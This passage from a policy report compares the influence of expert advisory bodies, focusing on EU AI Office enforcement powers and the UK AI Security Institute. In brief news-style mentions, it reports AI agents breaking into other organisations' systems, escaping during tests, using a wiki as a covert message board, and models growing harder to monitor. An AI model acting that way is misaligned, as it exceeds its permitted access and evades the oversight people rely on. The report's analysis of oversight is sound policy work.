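The Office can also evaluate the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, a law firm's copy of the text, specifically mentions a qualified alert as a reason to investigate systemic risk. An alert therefore gives the panel some leverage, because the Office does not first have to show that the developer's documents were inadequate. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the testing.

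If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Office will usually discuss it with the developer before the Commission orders anything. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Otherwise the Commission can require changes or take the model off the market, and it can fine a developer that does not comply.

The Act permits the Commission to take each of these steps but does not require it to. A qualified alert is therefore still advice, and the panel's influence depends on whether officials choose to act. British ministers, by contrast, must consult their drugs council before they change a drug's classification, although they can then ignore its advice.

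The Commission has not announced a qualified alert, but the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, whether people can still monitor them, and AI that improves itself. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to explain reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The panel may have prompted this, but researchers were already worried about the subject, and the Commission could easily have chosen it on its own.

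### The first four months

On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

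According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine for not responding only after that.

Virkkunen said the first requests did not go to every developer because the Commission was already in close contact with some. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

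OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to the Commission, which has not yet decided what to do. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

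The Commission has therefore not announced a fine, a restriction on a model or an evaluation under Article 92, but it has made threats. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic had offered the agency access to a Mythos model before the powers took effect, so these tests are not good evidence that compulsion works.

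The Office also has few people to do the testing. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. The British institute has more than twice as many technical specialists. Outside experts could make up some of the difference, but the Office can make little use of a right to inspect source code without enough people who can understand it.

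This short record limits the comparison with the voluntary institutes. No company is known to have refused the Office access to a model, so nobody has seen whether it could overcome a refusal or how long that would take. The evidence so far concerns documents, which companies can hand over much more easily than an unreleased model.

### Evidence that powers improve compliance

The training summaries are the best evidence that companies respond to enforcement. Developers had to publish them from August 2025, but a year later many had published little or nothing. AIAL, an Irish research group, found that many more submitted summaries as enforcement started (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It found 39 in total and estimated that another 20 were missing. The timing suggests that the prospect of a fine persuaded companies that the duty alone had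 not, although some may have already planned to finish by then.

The October requests also support the case for legal powers. Two companies had decided what to disclose, and the Office was able to insist on more. The quality of their replies would be even better evidence, but the Commission has not published them.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Office's powers have not clearly made companies report faster. Before the powers took effect, it became public that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. A later incident raised the same concern about reporting.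 On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The company had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

### Delayed models

The most common objection to such powers is that companies will release their models later in Europe, or not at all. The best figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

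The researchers found 68 delays or non-releases in the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay.

Companies themselves more often blame the AI Act, along with data protection and competition rules, according to Euronews (2026). But they have an interest in weakening those rules, so their explanations need independent support. The researchers relied on public sources to work out the reasons, so some of their own attributions probably depend on what companies chose to say.

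The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but companies delayed more releases in the EU. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If they are right, the AI Office could prevent some delays by quickly explaining what it expects, without giving up any powers.

Most of the delays also did little to keep Europeans from the best models. The UK always had the highest-ranked model as soon as the United States did. The web version of Claude 3 Opus was unavailable in the EU for 71 days while the model ranked highest, but European developers could build applications with it from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any public release in the UK or the EU. The US export controls that later made Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos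 models were a greater obstacle than any European rule that year.

These figures are weak evidence about the Office's new powers, because they include only ten months in which the Act's duties applied to general-purpose models and none in which the Commission could enforce them. A similar count for 2027 would be a much fairer test. Even then, a higher rate would not necessarily count against the Act, which is meant to make companies hold back models whose risks they cannot control.

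### Guarded answers and legal disputes

There is some evidence that companies disclose as little as they can. Before the first requests, Euractiv reported that many training summaries contained only brief information. The Act also lets a company's lawyers answer for it, which may make the answers more guarded, although the company remains responsible for any misleading answers.

The Office also has trouble checking the answers. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, The Future Society and two other groups argued that the Act's strictest duties rely on what developers report about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. Their argument supports stronger enforcement, but it also implies that the power to demand information is of limited use without the expertise to test it.

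Legal disputes could also slow the Office down. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), draft procedural rules published in October would give the Office five years to impose a fine, and any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Officials evidently expect some cases to be long. A company can also ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine.

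The first dispute may be over whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Several lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Office's authority. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans argue instead that the escapes could show that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

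A broad reading of the exemption would make it hard for the Commission to evaluate models before release, which *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes as one of its new powers. The Office could then compel access mainly to models that companies already sell, while the British institute, which has to ask for access, would continue to see some models before release.

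## Which design features go with influence

Legal powers are the most obvious feature that could give expert findings more effect, but advisory bodies differ in many other ways too. The table rates 17 cases on eight design features and three outcomes. "Part" means a feature was weak, informal or present only at times, and a question mark means the evidence is inconclusive. A body's findings count as linked to powers if they can trigger action by someone able to compel others, or if the law requires them before such action. Direct influence is "strong" if the claim that the body influenced at least one decision passes all four checks. The table omits SAGE because its members and tasks change with each emergency.

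| Case | Client asked | Duty to respond | Place in calendar | Information nobody else has | Controls publication | Protected money and leaders | Form of advice | Linked to powers | Direct influence | Indirect influence | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Yes | No | No | No | Part | No | Options | No | Weak | Likely | Closed 1995 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Part | Recommends | Part | Weak | Likely | Since 1993 |
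| Israel's commission | No | ? | Part | No | ? | No | Recommends | Yes | Weak | ? | Lapsed 2006 |
| Germany's TAB | Yes | No | No | Part | No | Part | Options | No | Some | Likely | Since 1990 |
| France's OPECST | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes | ? | Recommends | Yes | Strong | Likely | Since 1983 |
| Britain's POST | Part | No | No | No | ? | Part | Briefings | No | Not shown | ? | Since 1989 |
| European Parliament's STOA | Yes | No | No | No | ? | ? | Options | No | Not shown | ? | Since 1987 |
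| Danish Board of Technology | Part | No | No | Part | Yes | No | Recommends | No | Some | Likely | Lost public status 2012 |
| Rathenau Instituut | Part | ? | No | No | Yes | Part | Recommends | No | Some | ? | Since 1986 |
| Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Recommends | No | Strong | Likely | Closed 2011 |
| Warnock committee | Yes | ? | No | No | ? | – | Recommends | No | Strong | Likely | One-off |
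| UK drugs council | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Part | Part | Recommends | Part | Some | ? | Since 1971 |
| UK flooding study | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | ? | – | Options | Part | Some | Likely | One-off |
| UK pandemic exercise, 2016 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | – | Recommends | No | Weak | Weak | One-off |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | No | Yes | Part | No | Findings | No | Not shown | Likely | Since 2023 |
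| US AI testing centre | Part | No | No | Part | No | No | Findings | No | Not shown | Likely | Since 2023, renamed twice |
| EU AI Office and its scientific panel | Part | No | No | Yes | ? | Part | Alerts | Yes | Too early | Too early | Too early |

All three bodies with strong direct influence made recommendations, and none had much information that others lacked. The British government closed one of the three despite its influence. Indirect influence is likely in most cases, so it does little to distinguish good designs from bad ones.

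### Comparing similar bodies

Comparing pairs of similar bodies is a fairer test than counting rows, because the two bodies in each pair share some of the other possible causes of influence.

A request for advice does not by itself bring influence. The American and German offices both worked on requests from committees, but few decisions can be traced to either. The Warnock committee and the drugs council both answered ministers' questions, with very different results. Ministers had no policy on embryos to defend when they appointed Warnock, whereas Gordon Brown had made his preference on cannabis clear before the council reported. These cases suggest that a request helps when the person asking has not yet decided.

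Finland's experience also suggests that a duty to respond has little direct influence. The government must report every year on resolutions from the Committee for the Future, but few decisions follow from them. Comparing Finland with Israel cannot show the effect of this duty alone, because the two bodies differ in almost everything else. The duty probably helps debate more than it changes decisions. Koskimaa and Raunio cite the policy scholar Jonathan Boston's argument that regular reports at least prevent politicians from keeping long-term questions off the agenda entirely.

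A guaranteed place in the decision calendar is not enough for influence, as a comparison of the drugs council, which has one, with Warnock, which had none, shows. Finland suggests that timing matters too. The committee usually replies to the government at the end of a parliamentary term, when little can come of its reply. Finnish ministries publish their own "future reviews" shortly before each election, so that parties can use them when they negotiate the next government's programme. That timing is much better, although it does not prove that the reviews change the programme.

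Exclusive information is clearly not enough for influence either. The British and American AI bodies can both run tests that most outsiders cannot, but the British one has had more influence. Only officials had the findings of the 2016 pandemic exercise, and they did little with them. No pair shows whether such information helps when other conditions are right.

The evidence is better for control over publication. The British institute kept publishing findings on the leading American models in 2026, while the American centre apparently could not. In their documents that year, developers credited the British testers with finding weaknesses but did not credit the Americans with any. But the British institute also had far more money and staff, and closer ties to the head of government. In September, the institute's Jade Leung became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's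 AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Any of these advantages could explain part of the difference.

No body in the table had fully protected money and leaders, so the pairs can test only degrees of protection. The American office, which closed, depended on an annual spending bill, while TAB, which survived, works under a five-year contract. This is weak evidence that protection helps a body survive. Size could also explain the difference. Ganzevles and colleagues calculate that the American office was ten to fifteen times as big as the average European one, so closing it made a more visible saving. German politics alone can't explain TAB's survival, because the state of Baden-Württemberg decided in 2003 to stop funding its own assessment centre, as Cruz Castro and Sanz Menéndez note. The evidence for protecting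 leaders is clearer, because the American AI centre lost one director after four days and the next after three months.

The pairs don't show whether recommendations work better than options, because the American and German offices both offered options, and Warnock and the drugs council both made recommendations. The French office's record suggests that recommendations work better, but its influence is also easier to detect.

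Linking an advisory body to formal powers has the most inconsistent results. Israel's commissioner could delay bills but had little effect, and the post no longer exists. Ministers must by law consult the drugs council before they reclassify a drug, but they have repeatedly overruled it. The AI Office, however, obtained documents that companies had not volunteered and that the British institute could not have demanded. Results probably differ because the powers affect different people. Israel's commissioner could obstruct the same politicians who decided whether to keep the post. The AI Office's powers affect companies, which can lobby against the Office but cannot abolish it. If this is right, the Finnish trade-off between influence and survival applies mainly to powers over those a body advises, and much less to powers over third parties.

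### Relevant, credible and legitimate at once

A well-known theory puts more weight on how users see the advice than on the formal design of the body. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, developed it from research on American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. They argue that information needs three qualities in the eyes of its users:

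- **Salience**, or relevance. It bears on a choice the user actually faces, and arrives at the right time and in the right detail.
- **Credibility**. The user believes that it meets scientific standards. People who cannot check the science often judge it by who took part and whether the organisation has been right before.
- **Legitimacy**. The user believes that the process was fair and considered the interests and values of the people concerned.

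Advice can fail if it lacks any one of them. The countries that were supposed to use the Global Biodiversity Assessment largely ignored it because it covered questions that did not interest them. Participants from developing countries questioned the early work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change because it included too few of their scientists.

The three qualities can also conflict. Advisers who work closely with politicians are more likely to answer the right question, but others may suspect that politics has biased the science. Keeping advisers separate from politicians protects their credibility but makes them more likely to miss what politicians need to know. Cash and colleagues think the most important quality can change over time. The US national climate assessment, for example, began with regional groups that helped choose the questions, and later left the analysis to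 experts.

The 2002 claim was that advice works only if it has enough of all three qualities for several audiences at once. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003) makes a weaker claim, that advisory efforts are "more likely to be effective" when they combine the three.

The cases fit the weaker claim fairly well. The lead report answered a question that already worried ministers, came from respected scientists, and followed an invitation to the public to name its concerns. The Danish Board's citizens' panels probably made its work more legitimate, but fewer members of parliament were asking for its help by the time parliament cut its grant. The Warnock report became more relevant over time. Many British MPs opposed its advice in 1985 but found it useful in 1990, once they wanted the medical benefits of embryo research.

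TAB's blackout study counts against the claim that the three qualities are sufficient for influence. It had cross-party backing and came from a trusted office, but it had no known effect on a rule or budget. OPECST's record counts against the claim that all three are necessary. By 2016 many people saw OPECST as pro-nuclear, but its members still secured the law they wanted on reversible burial. The strong version of the theory requires legitimacy with several audiences, and OPECST had lost it with at least one. A defender could reply that the other legislators accepted OPECST and were the audience that mattered, but that would support only a weaker version of the theory.

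The drugs council shows how hard the theory is to refute. Its advice on cannabis was timely and expert, and the minister rejected it the day it appeared. One could reasonably say the advice lacked relevance, because the council had studied harm while the minister cared about the message a drug's class sends. But one could probably find a missing quality after any failure, so a proper test would rate the three qualities before anyone knew the decision.

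Later researchers have used the theory more than they have tested it. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for example, uses the three qualities as a framework to study how committee design matters. Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, still describe their own evidence for the theory's usefulness as tentative.

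### Few cases and a hidden cause

Seventeen cases are too few to separate the effects of eight features, especially because the features tend to occur together. The sample also favours bodies that left good records or had a famous success. Cruz Castro and Sanz Menéndez point out that most case studies of parliamentary offices cover only countries where such offices took root. These studies leave out places such as Spain, where a 1989 proposal for an office failed after an early election replaced the politicians behind it.

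Political will is the most serious rival explanation. The French law on nuclear waste, the decision on leaded petrol and the rules on embryo research all came when the government already needed a policy, so the advisers may get credit for changes that would have happened anyway.

Comparing the British and American AI bodies provides a partial test, because both governments faced the same incidents in summer 2026. Prime Minister Burnham used the British institute's argument in public, while the White House largely worked around its own centre. A crisis alone is therefore not enough to make a government use its advisers. But the two leaders also wanted different things, so the comparison can't rule out political will as a cause. Events had also made AI more urgent for Burnham, who told the Liaison Committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had gained prominence since July, according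 to The Straits Times.

Even if a government acts only because of a crisis, advice can determine what it does, as Bataille's report probably did for French nuclear waste. Design features may matter most by ensuring that a specific, trusted proposal exists when politicians suddenly need one.

### How AI safety institutes differ from older bodies

AI safety institutes produce test results as well as reports, and developers can act on test results without any minister reading them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the policy research organisation IAPS, places safety testing at the centre of the British, American and Japanese institutes, none of which had regulatory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that the British institute had found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. If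 a developer fixes one of these vulnerabilities, the institute has had a direct effect that the German or American technology offices could rarely have achieved.

Test results also make influence easier to trace, because a company can name the flaw and the tester who found it. The institute's methods may spread even when governments ignore its findings. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use its open-source testing software, Inspect.

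The institutes also depend on the companies they test. Firms sometimes refused to cooperate with older bodies too, but TAB could still study a blackout when utilities withheld their emergency plans, whereas an institute cannot test an unreleased model without access to it. IAPS also records a concern that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. A tester that will need the company's permission again has a reason to soften its findings, and outsiders may suspect it of doing so even when it has not.

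Other governments can interfere too. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The British testers lost their main source of information without any company deciding on its own to refuse them, and regained access after 17 days.

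The subject also changes much faster. If the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about twelvefold during an 18-month study of the kind the Office of Technology Assessment produced, and roughly fivefold in the year that British governments customarily had to answer the Royal Commission. Advice on what current models can do will therefore go out of date quickly. Advice that defines an unacceptable danger could last longer, as Warnock's 14-day limit did. But a limit on AI would need regular tests to show which models had reached it, whereas embryos develop at much the same speed every year.

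### What the record implies for the main reforms

A statute protects an advisory body less than its supporters often hope. Legislatures established both the Office of Technology Assessment and the Danish Board by statute, and politicians ended the funding of both. A statute is more useful against a minister who wants to change a body's purpose quietly. The British and American AI institutes both lost the word "safety" from their names without a vote. A statutory body can also survive years of disagreement with ministers, as the drugs council did, although its chair lost the post. A law for an AI institute would therefore be most useful if it specified the institute's tasks and limited the reasons for dismissing its director.

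It would not secure the institute's budget. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest British Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but does not say how much will go to the institute. Spending on flood defence rose after a disaster and was later cut, so money given during an alarm is weak evidence of lasting support.

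Guaranteed access has a stronger case, because everything else an institute does depends on it. The AI Office's requests suggest that companies disclose more when they must, but no one has yet used its powers to obtain an unwilling company's unreleased model. An institute would also need enough experts to use its right of access. Narayan (2026), a minister, recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Britain created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This history supports giving an institute both powers and staff.

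A British law could not fully solve the problem of September 2026, because an American company facing a British demand for a model and a White House request to withhold it would probably have obeyed its own government. A right of access would therefore work best alongside an agreement with Washington. Better technology might also reduce the need for trust. The Cabinet Office plans to support AI verification, which would help outsiders check companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems.

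The right to publish probably offers the most benefit with the fewest drawbacks. Secrecy made it easier for officials to neglect the lessons of the 2016 pandemic exercise, and the American centre's silence on American models also kept outsiders from asking questions. Publication cannot make a minister agree, as the drugs council found, but it lets legislators and journalists compare the advice with the decision. The best objection is that companies will share less if they expect the information to be published. Delaying publication briefly to allow repairs and exempting details useful to attackers would meet much of that concern. The people who use the right would also need some protection, or the government could replace them.

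A duty to respond is easy to impose and has modest effects. The Royal Commission got answers to most of its reports, but two still had none years later. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report did better because it had a six-month limit for responses and numbered recommendations, so the government had to state which it rejected and why. In Finland, the recommendations are vague, so officials can report every year without anyone learning whether they complied. An AI institute would need a deadline of weeks, at least for urgent findings, and would have to make specific requests, which the British institute's November letter mostly did not do.

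The record contains the least evidence about a power to stop a release. None of the older bodies had a comparable power over companies, and the Commission has not yet used the one it holds. Israel's commission shows the risk of giving advisers power to obstruct their clients, but a power over developers would be different. A more relevant risk is that companies would become guarded with their testers. This favours having the institute provide evidence and ministers make the decision, in line with the House of Commons committee's November report. The law could still require a minister or regulator to decide, within a fixed time, whether a serious finding justified a restriction.

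Such a rule would not guarantee that the authority followed the evidence. The American government took Anthropic's models offline in the summer of 2026, with no sign that findings from the government's own testing centre had shaped the decision. A power to stop releases can therefore make an institute more influential or leave it irrelevant, depending on whether the power's holder must consider the institute's tests.

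Government purchasing offers a milder way to give findings consequences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the British institute help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met them. Officials could try this sooner than a ban, and a company that disliked the requirements could still sell to other customers. But it would affect only what the government and its suppliers buy, so it would do nothing about a dangerous model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.
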